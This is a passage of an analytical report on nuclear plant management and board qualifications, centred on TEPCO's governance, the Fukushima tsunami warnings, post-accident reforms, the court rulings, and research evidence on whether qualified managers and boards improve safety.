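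Three trained assessors each watched two candidates per exercise and changed candidates between exercises, so that every candidate had three different observers. The assessors scored the candidates separately before agreeing on a rating for each competence. Candidates who reached the required level could apply for future vacancies, for which three interviewers asked them for specific examples of their past behaviour.

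This process is much more careful than counting years of service, and it reduces the influence of any one boss. But the exercises did not test technical knowledge, which candidates had to have already. Only the paperwork exercise covered "analysis", which is probably the competence most relevant to questioning a safety case. The document also reports no comparison of how well the people who passed went on to do in the job.

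EDF used different criteria to identify future top managers. From 1997, a manager rated each candidate on nine qualities, none of which concerned safety or technical knowledge: ambition, endurance, dynamism, anticipation, height of vision, pertinence, communication, directing and charisma. EDF also offered eight courses for future senior executives, none of them about nuclear safety. They included 12 days on management economics and 22 days on general culture, including philosophy, the arts and museum visits. EDF had 125,000 employees and many businesses besides nuclear power, so some of these people would never have been responsible for a reactor, but others would.

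Nuclear Electric, a British operator, reviewed its managers every year to see who could replace whom. Its appraisal form described each competence at successive levels. The safety scale ran from complying with the rules, through removing hazards, to providing the resources for a company-wide programme. A supervisor and a director could therefore use the same scale, but its top level measured support for safety more than understanding of the plant.

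The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro put more emphasis on nuclear work. It ran a five-week course, developed with INPO, for up to 12 senior plant managers at a time. They studied real management problems with experienced mentors, spent two weeks visiting plants that none of them managed, and went home with action plans for their supervisors to follow up. But in August 1997, the company decided to take seven of its reactors out of service after a review by outside specialists found serious weaknesses in its management. The course may have been part of the remedy, but the case suggests that a company's training programme is weak evidence of how well its managers perform.

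Training only the lower levels can also cause problems. One plant trained its first-line managers first, and they soon clashed with their bosses because the bosses did not know or use the new methods. The company had to design a course for middle and senior managers as well.

According to the document, laws in many countries require plant managers to have a formal qualification or a kind of licence, so the absence of one in the United States and Britain is a choice and does not prove that licensing managers is impractical. The contributors thought such a licence would be credible only if it assessed job-specific competences. The IAEA's *Assessing behavioural competencies of employees in nuclear facilities* (2020) later returned to how to assess behaviour.

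### Owners and boards

The IAEA's glossary defines senior management as the person or people who direct and control an organization at the highest level. This could include a board of directors, so some of the duties in GSR Part 2 may apply to boards that direct and control their companies at that level. But a non-executive director who meets the managers six times a year is in a different position from a chief executive, and GSR Part 2 does not set out separate duties for the two.

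The IAEA's new guide, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2026), goes a little further. It came out in May 2026, ten years after the requirements it explains. The late draft of August 2025, the IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), says that a facility's owners should actively oversee its safety performance and "challenge the senior management on safety matters". The final wording may differ slightly.

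This is the closest the IAEA comes to placing a duty on a board, which normally acts for the owners. It is only a recommendation, and the draft does not specify what owners need to know before they can challenge anyone. The draft does recommend that managers at all levels take training themselves, partly to set an example to their staff.

The IAEA is also revising SSR-2/2. The draft it sent to governments for comment, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, would require a "governance model" for monitoring, controlling and directing the organization that runs a plant, as well as independent oversight and training programmes to develop leaders. The independent overseers would report their view of the plant's performance to senior managers. If those managers caused the plant's problems, the overseers would need a way to reach the board, but the draft lets each company decide the reporting lines.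 The draft's requirements on governance, staffing and training set no qualification for directors.

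## TEPCO's management and board before and after Fukushima

Three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami knocked out almost all of its power supplies and cooling. About 160,000 people fled the area, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026). The senior managers of the plant's licensee, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), included experienced nuclear engineers. Less than three years before the accident, some of them had seen a calculation that a tsunami could rise far above the site, and had put off acting on it.

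Stricter qualifications for managers would have helped only if ignorance caused the delay. Instead, the people who understood the danger might have failed to convey it to the board, or managers might have understood it well enough but had reasons not to act. TEPCO's history contains examples of all three.

### Falsified inspection records

In August 2002 TEPCO disclosed that its staff had hidden problems found in reactor inspections. It investigated 29 items, starting from two that General Electric had reported, and found that staff had handled 16 improperly. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) also describes improper conduct in official leak tests on the containment vessel of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator suspended that unit for a year, and by mid-April 2003 TEPCO had shut down all its reactors for checks. The president and five executives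 resigned.

The scandal arose because staff hid cracks, not because they were unaware of them. Cracking had been expensive for TEPCO since the 1970s. In the 1975 financial year, work to deal with it helped cut its nuclear plants' output to about 19% of capacity. Until 2003 Japan had no approved guidelines for running a reactor with a crack that engineers judged harmless, so reporting one meant a long shutdown. TEPCO later acknowledged this as one of the reasons for the cover-ups.

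TEPCO thought its nuclear departments were too closed, so it moved in managers from the rest of the company, which created a new problem. In July 2003 it put one of them in charge of the engineering department at a nuclear power station, which had about 200 people, including the group responsible for reactor safety. A manager who had held the post later admitted that he hadn't thought he could run the department.

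TEPCO had appointed an outsider to make the department more honest, but the new manager could not judge its work. The following year TEPCO divided some of the department's safety work among other groups. Nuclear staff often said this was done to make the job manageable for an outsider, although TEPCO found little documentary evidence of that. In Britain, the licensee would have had to show that the new manager was a suitably qualified and experienced person, and to assess the reorganization before making it.

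The company also wrote thick manuals and began recording every small fault in the same way as a serious one. This probably made it harder to hide problems, but it also took up the time of people who might have been thinking about larger dangers. It did not end the scandals. In November 2006 TEPCO announced that staff had falsified seawater temperature data at another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

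### Early warnings about flooding

In 2002 TEPCO finished a programme of measures against severe accidents and decided that they were sufficient, although it already had some evidence that they were not. In December 1999 a storm had flooded the Blayais plant in France and caused a loss of power. TEPCO studied why the French flood defences had failed and concluded that its own plants had allowed for the worst conceivable conditions. It paid little attention to how easily water could disable all of a plant's power supplies at once.

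In 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power, and its emergency generators failed to start. TEPCO told the Japanese authorities, who accepted this, that good maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely. Three years later the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. The event rated zero on the international scale of nuclear accidents, and TEPCO largely ignored it.

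In 1991 seawater leaked from a corroded pipe at Fukushima Daiichi, flooded the basement of Unit 1 and disabled an emergency generator. In 2006 a trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what tsunamis of various heights would do to Unit 5 and what measures might help. Nobody seriously evaluated the trainee's suggestions at the time, though some of them still looked useful to TEPCO in 2013.

Hardly any of this reached senior management in a useful form. In November 2010 the nuclear division's risk committee discussed severe accidents, but only as a risk that government regulation of them might force the company to buy expensive equipment. The company-wide risk committee accepted that description in February 2011, a month before the accident, without discussing a nuclear disaster.

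### The 15.7-metre estimate

When TEPCO first applied to build the plant, it assumed a maximum tsunami height of about 3.1 metres, based on the 1960 tsunami from Chile. In 2002 it raised the estimate to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, so the higher estimate still seemed to leave a comfortable margin.

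The new figure depended on where TEPCO assumed large earthquakes could happen. It did not include a great tsunami starting off the coast of Fukushima, because there was no record of one. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, including that stretch. TEPCO decided to leave the question to the civil engineers' society.

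In 2008, while TEPCO was checking its plants against new earthquake guidelines, its engineers ran a simulation based on the government body's assumption. They took a model of an earthquake that had caused a great tsunami farther north and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. The simulated water reached a maximum of 15.7 metres, nearly 6 metres above the ground where the four reactors stood.

Later court cases revealed who had seen this figure. On 10 June 2008 the engineers showed it to Sakae Muto, a nuclear engineer and the deputy head of the nuclear division. On 31 July he decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the matter before TEPCO committed to any construction. One of the engineers testified that he had expected Muto to approve countermeasures and felt the strength drain out of him. Muto's superior, Ichiro Takeguro, knew of the estimate by 2009.

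The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, heard much less. In February 2009 both attended a meeting where a senior nuclear manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Both men had made their careers on the business side of the company, and Katsumata later testified that he had left such matters to the nuclear division. The estimate does not appear to have gone to the full board for a decision. TEPCO reported it to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

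### Why TEPCO deferred action

Muto had some reason to seek a second opinion, since the estimate depended on a contested assumption and a sea wall would have cost several tens of billions of yen. It is much harder to defend how little TEPCO did in the meantime. It did not formally commission the society's review until June 2009. It set up a working group on tsunami measures in August 2010, and only because the person coordinating the issue was worried about further delay.

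TEPCO conceded in 2013 that it could have made the battery rooms watertight or prepared backup power without waiting for the society's answer, and that this might have prevented the worst of the accident. Its managers had thought mostly about walls to keep the sea out completely. They also feared that admitting any need for protection would make the public and the regulator conclude that the plant was unsafe, and that it would have to close until the work was finished.

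Missing expertise was part of the problem. The tsunami specialists were civil engineers whom TEPCO had not trained in how a reactor fails. The reactor safety staff did not realize that the society's method could not rule out a large earthquake off Fukushima. Each group lacked knowledge that the other had, and the managers were responsible for combining it.

But Muto would have known without a course that seawater damages electrical equipment. His case points more to incentives. TEPCO was willing to spend tens of billions of yen repairing a crack that would otherwise keep a reactor shut, even where the repair did little for safety. It did not build watertight battery rooms, which would not have increased electricity output.

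TEPCO's chairman and president are the best example of expertise not reaching the top of the company. TEPCO admitted that people throughout the company habitually left technical matters to the nuclear division and used the specialized nature of those matters as an excuse. Even without the expertise to check the tsunami model, a president from the procurement department could have asked what would happen to the reactors if the water reached 14 metres, and an honest answer would have been alarming.

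### What the inquiries said about management

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission (NAIIC) led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. Its ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In July 2012 the commission rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. It found that the regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several opportunities to act, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

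NAIIC also described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulator as "regulatory capture", in which a regulated company gains control over its regulator. One reason was the regulator's lack of expertise, according to a document published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). An official who knows less than the company will find it hard to insist on an expensive change. TEPCO admitted that its federation of electricity companies had strongly opposed making measures against severe accidents compulsory.

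According to the passage in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission found the root causes of the disaster in organizational and regulatory systems "rather than issues relating to the competency of any specific" person. Kurokawa went further in his preface to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. He wrote that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have produced the same result.

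Replacing one qualified executive with another would probably have helped more than Kurokawa's argument implies, because managers design many of the systems he criticized. For example, a chairman could have changed the risk committee's agenda without anyone's permission.

A separate government inquiry, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, also reported in July 2012 and criticized TEPCO for weak crisis management and for failing to train people for severe accidents. The lack of training was a serious problem on the night of the accident, when the emergency headquarters at Fukushima Daiichi believed until about midnight that a cooling system at Unit 1 was still working. Its own engineering team had predicted that the water would fall to the top of the fuel at around 6 p.m., but the headquarters did not connect the conflicting reports.

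TEPCO's first account of the accident, published in June 2012, drew heavy criticism as self-justification. In its 2013 reform plan, the company instead admitted that the accident might have been preventable. It blamed weaknesses in safety awareness, technical ability and communication, which had reinforced one another for years. It said that every executive had considered safety the top priority but had assumed that the plants were already safe, and so had concentrated on keeping them running.

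This account is believable and fairly candid, although TEPCO had reasons to prefer it. A cycle of organizational weaknesses leaves nobody in particular to blame, and shareholders were already suing the former executives. The plan refers throughout to the "former nuclear power management", meaning the president and the directors concerned with nuclear power before June 2012.

### The outside monitoring committee

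In 2012 TEPCO set up a committee of five outside experts to supervise its reforms, led by Dale Klein, a former chairman of the NRC. That December, Klein said it had been difficult at first to get accurate information from TEPCO (Claims Journal, 2012). He thought the company had begun to accept responsibility for the accident but was still underestimating how hard it would be to change.

He soon had evidence for this. In July 2013, four months after promising to be open about risks, TEPCO admitted that contaminated groundwater from Fukushima Daiichi was reaching the sea. It had suspected this for some time. Klein publicly told TEPCO's president that the company's actions suggested it didn't know what it was doing.

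An insider could hardly have said this, which is a good argument for such a committee. But TEPCO had appointed the committee, and it could only advise. Like INPO at Peach Bottom, it could embarrass executives but had no authority to shut down a reactor.

### The internal oversight office

TEPCO's Nuclear Safety Oversight Office, created in 2013, has a more permanent role. It reports directly to the board on how executives manage nuclear safety, much as a British internal regulator does. TEPCO planned for about 20 staff, a quarter of them from outside the company, with roughly two based at each power station. The head also had to come from outside, and the first was John Crofts, a British safety specialist. Its staff can see any internal information on nuclear safety and attend any meeting about it.

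TEPCO had tried something similar after the 2002 scandal, when it created an audit department independent of the nuclear division. But the auditors mostly checked whether staff were following the manuals. They did not examine preparations for a severe accident, and they never identified a problem with top management. The nuclear division, tired of constant reviews, concentrated on avoiding criticism.

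The new office corrects the main fault in that design, because its remit includes the president's own safety awareness. An engineer worried about the 15.7-metre estimate previously had no obvious way to raise the concern without going through Muto, but could now take it to the office. The arrangement still depends on directors who can understand what the office tells them and are willing to act on it.

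### Training for executives

TEPCO used American courses for directors and executives, including INPO's, as a model. Its programme for all corporate officers covers the causes of the accident, the principles of reactor safety design, and examples from other companies.

People in line to lead the nuclear division get further training, in which they use the operators' simulator, study how severe accidents develop, and walk round the plant until they know where everything is. TEPCO planned to choose candidates partly from among its chief reactor engineers, who must hold a national licence. Each quarter it would assess its nuclear leaders against five kinds of behaviour, such as not underestimating natural hazards, with input from superiors, colleagues, subordinates, contractors and local residents. This is close to what the IAEA recommends, and more than the NRC or ONR requires of people at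 that level.

The plan does not mention a pass-fail examination for officers. An earlier leadership course, which ran from the 2002 scandal until the accident, shows how such efforts can fade. Trainees rated it highly, but as the years passed, hardly any senior nuclear managers came to watch, and the company made little use of what the trainees had learned.

Muto would probably have passed any technical test in the new programme. The training seems more likely to have helped Katsumata and Shimizu, who knew much less about reactors and had heard about the tsunami risk only in passing.

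### Changes to the board

In June 2012 TEPCO changed its corporate structure so that committees with a majority of outside directors nominate board members, set executives' pay and audit their work. Outside directors also became a majority on the board. A month later a government-backed fund invested 1 trillion yen and took just over half of the votes. Since then the chairmen have included a lawyer and former heads of a steelmaker, the engineering group Hitachi and a chemical company.

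Keisuke Yokoo, a former head of a securities firm, was due to take over as chairman at the shareholders' meeting on 25 June 2026. FACTA's *東電「外部資本注入」／ろくな実績なき「横尾敬介新会長」抜擢の怪* (2026), a sceptical article in a Japanese business magazine, connects his appointment with TEPCO's search for outside capital and names five possible partners, including SoftBank and the American investment firm KKR.

These directors are much less likely than their predecessors to defer to the nuclear division out of loyalty, but they may still defer to it because they can't judge what it tells them. Shaw raised this objection to letting outside experience replace nuclear knowledge.

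A new board also inherits the old incentive to keep reactors running, which has probably grown stronger. TEPCO lost 454.2 billion yen in the year to March 2026 because of more than 900 billion yen in charges for decommissioning Fukushima Daiichi, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026). Its current business plan, NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), has a section on how the state will recover its money. As the main shareholder, the government therefore wants TEPCO to earn a profit as well as to be safe. ONR tries to keep owners' representatives from dominating a licensee's board for much the same reason.

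### JANSI

Japan's nuclear industry founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) in November 2012, modeled on INPO. It replaced the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, founded in 2005, which had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice before the accident, as had the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Most of the two organizations' suggestions concerned routine operations, maintenance and radiation control, and TEPCO dealt with each one separately without looking for a common cause.

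JANSI's reputation suffered badly in 2026 because another company, Chubu Electric, had manipulated the earthquake data behind its application to restart the Hamaoka plant. According to FACTA's *ソフトバンクが本命／東電にKKRら外部資本導入で崩れ去る「九電力体制」* (2026), the company ignored repeated warnings from its own employees. The deception continued until the regulator, acting on an outside tip, began to investigate in February 2025.

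In September 2026 three successive presidents of Chubu, including the current president and the chairman, announced their resignations. The company also withdrew its application to restart Hamaoka, according to J-CAST ニュース's *浜岡原発のデータ不正に12億円の料金過大徴収 中部電力「不祥事まみれ」でも揺るがない経営、賃上げも続く* (2026). The nuclear engineer Tetsuo Sawada had already asked, in much cruder language, whether the affair showed that JANSI and a sister organization were useless.

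That may be a little unfair to JANSI, whose reviewers look mainly at how people run a plant and might have had no reason to recalculate the earthquake data in a licence application. But the industry created JANSI because companies had failed to question one another about natural hazards, and the falsified data concerned one.

### The regulator's test of fitness

TEPCO's next chance to run a reactor was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, the world's largest nuclear power plant. Japanese law requires a reactor applicant to have the technical capability to operate the plant properly. Like the American requirement that an applicant be "technically qualified", this is vague about what a president or director must know.

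The NRA gave the requirement unusual weight for TEPCO. In 2017 it publicly questioned the company's leaders and demanded commitments from its president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa. He promised, among other things, that TEPCO would complete the decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi, would not put profit ahead of safety, and would make the president responsible for nuclear safety. In December the NRA approved the safety design of Units 6 and 7. It also had TEPCO write the promises into the plant's legally binding operating safety rules.

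Of the regulators described so far, the NRA has come closest to testing a particular company's leadership. It tested the leaders' intentions much more than their knowledge, though, and a president can promise to put safety first without understanding a tsunami calculation. The promises are useful mainly because the NRA can hold the company to them later.

### The security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

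In September 2020 an employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa took a colleague's identity card, got past the guards and entered the control room. TEPCO told the NRA's staff the next day, but the staff did not inform the commissioners until January 2021. In the meantime the commissioners approved the safety rules containing Kobayakawa's promises.

Inspectors then found that equipment for detecting intruders had been out of order in many places since March 2020, and that the substitute measures were inadequate. In April 2021 the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. After its own investigation, TEPCO blamed weak awareness of risk, poor knowledge of conditions at the site, and a weak ability to correct problems, which are very similar to the faults it had admitted in 2013.

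Understanding that a broken alarm needs repair takes no advanced expertise. But security was confidential and handled by a small group, and senior managers did not know how bad the problems had become. By then the oversight office had existed for seven years and the executives had completed their training. The reforms had concentrated on reactor accidents, which may be why the old habits survived in security, an area fewer people looked at.

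TEPCO replaced the plant's general manager and moved part of its nuclear headquarters to Niigata. The NRA inspected the plant for more than two years and reviewed the company's fitness again. In December 2023 the NRA lifted the ban and concluded that it had no reason to change its 2017 judgement. The ban had cost TEPCO a great deal of income, so it probably got the directors' attention more than a committee's advice could.

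### The restart of Unit 6

PINA's *Japan restarts nuclear power plant almost 15 years since Fukushima disaster* (2026) reported that Unit 6 started up in January 2026. TEPCO stopped it within about a day after an alarm in the control rod equipment, and restarted it in February. The shutdown was mildly encouraging because the company accepted a publicly embarrassing delay, but the procedures also required it and the regulator was watching closely.

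Japanese rules require each nuclear plant to have a separate facility from which staff could control the reactor after a terrorist attack. On 26 November 2026 TEPCO pushed back its construction schedule for the one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. This will delay the operation of Unit 7 by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

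Less than a year of operation is too short to show whether the reforms have worked. Fukushima Daiichi ran for 40 years before the tsunami, and for most of that time its managers had what looked like good evidence that it was safe. A better test would be whether another warning that is uncertain and expensive to act on reaches the board in time for it to respond.

### The directors in court

Two sets of cases tested whether TEPCO's former leaders were personally to blame. In the criminal case, Katsumata, Takeguro and Muto faced charges of professional negligence causing death and injury. In the civil case, 48 shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf, so any damages would have gone to TEPCO. The main rulings were:

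| Date | Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Criminal | All three acquitted |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Shareholders | Four former executives ordered to pay 13.32 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal | Acquittals of Takeguro and Muto upheld |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Shareholders | Award overturned |

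The 2022 award was worth about $97 billion and covered the costs of decommissioning, compensation and decontamination. Fortune (2022) describes it as the first verdict against TEPCO executives. Shimizu was the fourth man liable. Divided equally among the four, the award came to more than 3 trillion yen each, which no individual could pay. But losing everything he owns is already a strong deterrent for a director, and a larger award would not strengthen it.

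### What the courts thought directors could foresee

The rulings depended largely on the government body's 2002 earthquake assessment. The district court in the shareholders' case found it "scientifically credible", so it held that the executives could have foreseen a massive tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The judges accepted that Muto could ask the civil engineers' society for advice, but thought he should not have left the plant unprotected while he waited, because watertight doors and walls around the vital equipment were a practical interim measure. TEPCO had conceded much the same in its reform plan.

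The criminal courts considered a different question, whether the warning was strong enough to justify a step as drastic as shutting the plant down until it was safe, which the prosecution argued the executives should have done. They decided that it was not. The Supreme Court held that the assessment would not have made the executives aware of a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground. *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (Maeda, 2025) explains that the decision followed existing case law, which weighs both what a person could foresee and what the person could reasonably have done about it. The case against Katsumata had ended with his death in October 2024.

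Until 2025, the criminal and civil rulings could be reconciled because a criminal conviction needs stronger proof than a civil judgment. That year, the Tokyo High Court reversed the shareholders' victory. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami and that the experts' predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The court also rejected the shareholders' attempt to raise their claim to 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan.

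The High Court's concern was reasonable, because companies receive many alarming predictions, most of which turn out to be wrong, and after a disaster it is easy to pick out the one that was right. If directors had to act on every such prediction, few reactors would run. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging.

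But the standard is a poor fit for nuclear safety. The most dangerous natural events are rare, so the evidence for them will usually be disputed until one happens. TEPCO's tsunami specialists had only about 400 years of records, while reactor designers normally account for any event they expect at least once in a million years. Under the High Court's approach, a director who receives an uncertain warning and commissions a study is fairly safe from liability, however long the study takes.

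The company itself remains liable because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage whether or not it was negligent. On 16 October 2026 the Sendai High Court ruled that TEPCO must again pay compensation, in a case brought by residents of the evacuated Tsushima district, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). The shareholders said in June 2025 that they would take their case against the former executives to the Supreme Court, which does not appear to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

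## Evidence on whether qualified management makes plants safer

The TEPCO manager who put off acting on the tsunami estimate was a nuclear engineer, so expertise at the top does not guarantee good decisions. It might still make them more likely. Qualification requirements depend on that assumption, which researchers have tested little.

There are three separate claims here: that training improves operators' performance, that competent managers make a plant safer, and that a board with nuclear expertise makes a plant safer. A study that supports one may provide no evidence for the others.

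### Operators' training

Before Three Mile Island, many plant owners had no simulator and sent their operators to one run by the reactor's vendor. Operators now routinely spend every sixth week in retraining, according to Lochbaum, and often rehearse an unfamiliar task in the simulator before doing it on the plant. The NRC bases its examinations on catalogues of what an operator must know and be able to do, with nearly 5,100 items for pressurized water reactors and nearly 7,000 for boiling water reactors. Where a candidate might once have had to define the pressure available at a pump's inlet, a recent question asked whether raising or lowering the pump would increase that pressure.

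All this practice probably has some effect, but examination results cannot show how large it is. Between 85% and 89% of candidates passed the NRC's written exams over a ten-year period. The NRC does not license the ones who fail, so nobody can find out how they would have run a reactor.

Better statistical evidence comes from a survey of nuclear workers. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, analysed 2,876 responses from 63 US sites (97% of all US sites). Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO. Workers rated 60 statements about their site's safety culture, meaning its shared beliefs and habits about safety. Three statements were about training, such as whether it gave people the knowledge they needed for their jobs. The researchers compared each site's average ratings with its safety record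 in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011.

Sites whose workers rated their training higher had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns in 2010. The correlation was −0.46, so differences in the ratings could account for about 21% of the variation in shutdowns (0.46 squared). For 2011 the correlation was only −0.09, which could account for less than 1%. The 2011 figure is the fairer test because the survey ran from June to August 2010, and an unplanned shutdown earlier that year could have led workers to rate their training lower.

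Training ratings better predicted how much production a site would lose to unplanned events in 2011, with a correlation of −0.44. But the study reports 220 correlations, and about 11 would look statistically significant by chance if nothing were related. Morrow and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause.

### The fall in unplanned shutdowns

The NRC counted about 530 unplanned shutdowns at US reactors in 1985 and about 52 in 2007. The number of significant events (the more serious incidents) per plant fell almost to zero over roughly the same period. Operator training improved greatly during those years, and Lochbaum thinks it helped prevent another accident like Three Mile Island, though other factors may also have contributed.

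These national trends cannot separate the effect of qualification rules from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The rules applied to every plant, so there is no comparison group. Utilities also improved their control rooms and maintenance, and INPO began rating them. Unplanned shutdowns cost utilities money, so owners had a reason to prevent them whatever the NRC required. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits two decades of improvement to the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the NRC's greater attention to the largest risks.

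### Plant managers

After Three Mile Island, the NRC told newly licensed plants to set up a group of five full-time engineers, independent of production, to learn from incidents at their own plant and others. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) examined how 13 plants responded. In 1982, Marcus's team interviewed 80 people who worked on safety reviews and compared each plant's arrangements with the NRC's model. Marcus called a plant "rule-bound" if it copied the model or did little more than the NRC expected, and "autonomous" if it adapted the model or went further on its own initiative.

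At two of the rule-bound plants, the new engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One plant manager indicated with his finger and thumb that he had acted on about a quarter of an inch of their huge stack of recommendations. Two of the autonomous plants had set up almost identical groups without being required to. Staff there said the engineers had years of operating experience and knew what was practical, and managers promptly carried out their recommendations.

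The table gives averages per plant.

| Measure | Rule-bound (5 plants) | Autonomous (8 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Reported events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Significant events | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| NRC's rating of management (1 is best, 3 is worst) | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Years in operation | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The large difference in human error remained after Marcus adjusted for the plants' age, size and finances, although 13 plants are very few for such adjustments. The differences in significant events and in the NRC's rating of management could be due to chance. That rating is the closest thing in the study to a measure of managers' competence.

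Marcus thought the plants' records perpetuated themselves, because a poor record led managers to follow rules to the letter, which kept the record poor, while a good record left them free to use their judgement. But the autonomous plants already had far fewer events in 1981, before the new arrangements, and about half of them were still planning or setting up those arrangements in 1982. A simpler explanation is that some plants were better run all along. The plants also reported their own events, and some report more readily than others.

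The study is stronger evidence about requirements than about managers. The plants with engineers in the car park had the group the NRC wanted but ignored it. A licensee could likewise appoint a qualified safety director to satisfy a rule and then ignore them.

Executives' decisions also depend on money. In *Leaders, Riverboat Gamblers, or Purposeful Unintended Consequences* (1988), Osborn and Jackson used utilities' earlier earnings growth and investment in nuclear plants to predict three measures of operating safety. Both predictors are financial, so the study bears much more on executives' incentives than on their qualifications.

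Morrow and colleagues came closer to measuring management. Sites where workers saw managers as more committed to safety had fewer inspection findings linked to safety culture in 2010, with a correlation of −0.44. In 2011 the correlation was weaker, at −0.21, and could have been due to chance. The study also measured how committed managers seemed to workers, rather than how competent they were.

### New owners and longer reviews

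The sale of a plant can replace much of its management at once. After US electricity markets were restructured, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers, whose prices regulators did not set. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change at the rest. Suppose shutdowns fell from 2 to 1 a year at the sold plants and from 2 to 1.4 at the rest. The estimated effect of the sale would be the extra reduction of 0.4 a year, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

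Hausman found that the plants generated more electricity after the sales and that safety improved, despite some policymakers' fears that the new owners would neglect it. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. That effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, so it is weak evidence. Even the larger estimate would not separate the effect of competence from that of the new owners' stronger financial reason to keep their reactors running.

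Regulators' scrutiny may matter too. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), reactors that had longer operating licence reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. A 10% longer review was associated with about 4% fewer events, after adjustment for many other differences. The reviews cover both the applicant's technical qualifications and the plant's design, and the study does not separate the two.

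### Boards

ONR commissioned researchers from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the University of Manchester to study whether good corporate governance contributes to good safety performance. *Exploring the relationships between corporate governance and safety* (Corbett, Clarke and Lekka, 2023) describes their literature search, which produced 67 papers, excluding duplicates. They read 16 in full and kept seven, none of which answered the question.

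The most relevant of the seven papers was a 2013 review of research on hospital boards. It found some evidence that boards at better-performing hospitals gave priority to patient safety and set measurable goals, and some of the studies it covered stressed the value of well-informed members with relevant expertise. Most of those studies looked at American hospitals at a single point in time, so they could not show whether good boards improved hospitals or well-run hospitals attracted good directors. Another of the seven used interviews with 34 board members at 13 Swedish companies about how they dealt with health and safety, but did not measure whether their approaches worked.

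Because there was so little evidence, the team examined ten disasters and failures, including the Fukushima accident, the Texas City refinery explosion, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the loss of two space shuttles, and deaths in the maternity services of two English hospital trusts. They compared investigators' reports on each organization with a British code of governance for large private companies. Eight themes recurred. One was poor understanding of risk, and most of the others were about behaviour, such as rejecting bad news, refusing to learn from earlier failures and avoiding responsibility.

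The investigators had seldom discussed who sat on the board, but after Texas City they recommended that BP appoint an additional non-executive director with experience of refineries and process safety.

Corbett and colleagues concluded that poor governance appears to contribute to poor safety, but that nobody has yet established that good governance leads to good safety. Even the first conclusion needs caution, because every organization in the sample had suffered a disaster. If eight of ten such boards discouraged bad news, but so did eight of ten boards at similar companies without disasters, the habit would not explain why some companies had disasters and others didn't. The researchers suspect that the faults they found may be common elsewhere, and that disasters bring in outsiders who find them. If so, the faults explain less of the difference between companies that have disasters and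 those that don't.

Shaw, who has watched more boards than most researchers have, believes that good governance has a key role in safety. He may well be right, but his opinion is not a substitute for a comparison. Companies have little reason to volunteer for a comparison, because a finding that their board is weak could damage their reputation and attract the regulator's attention.

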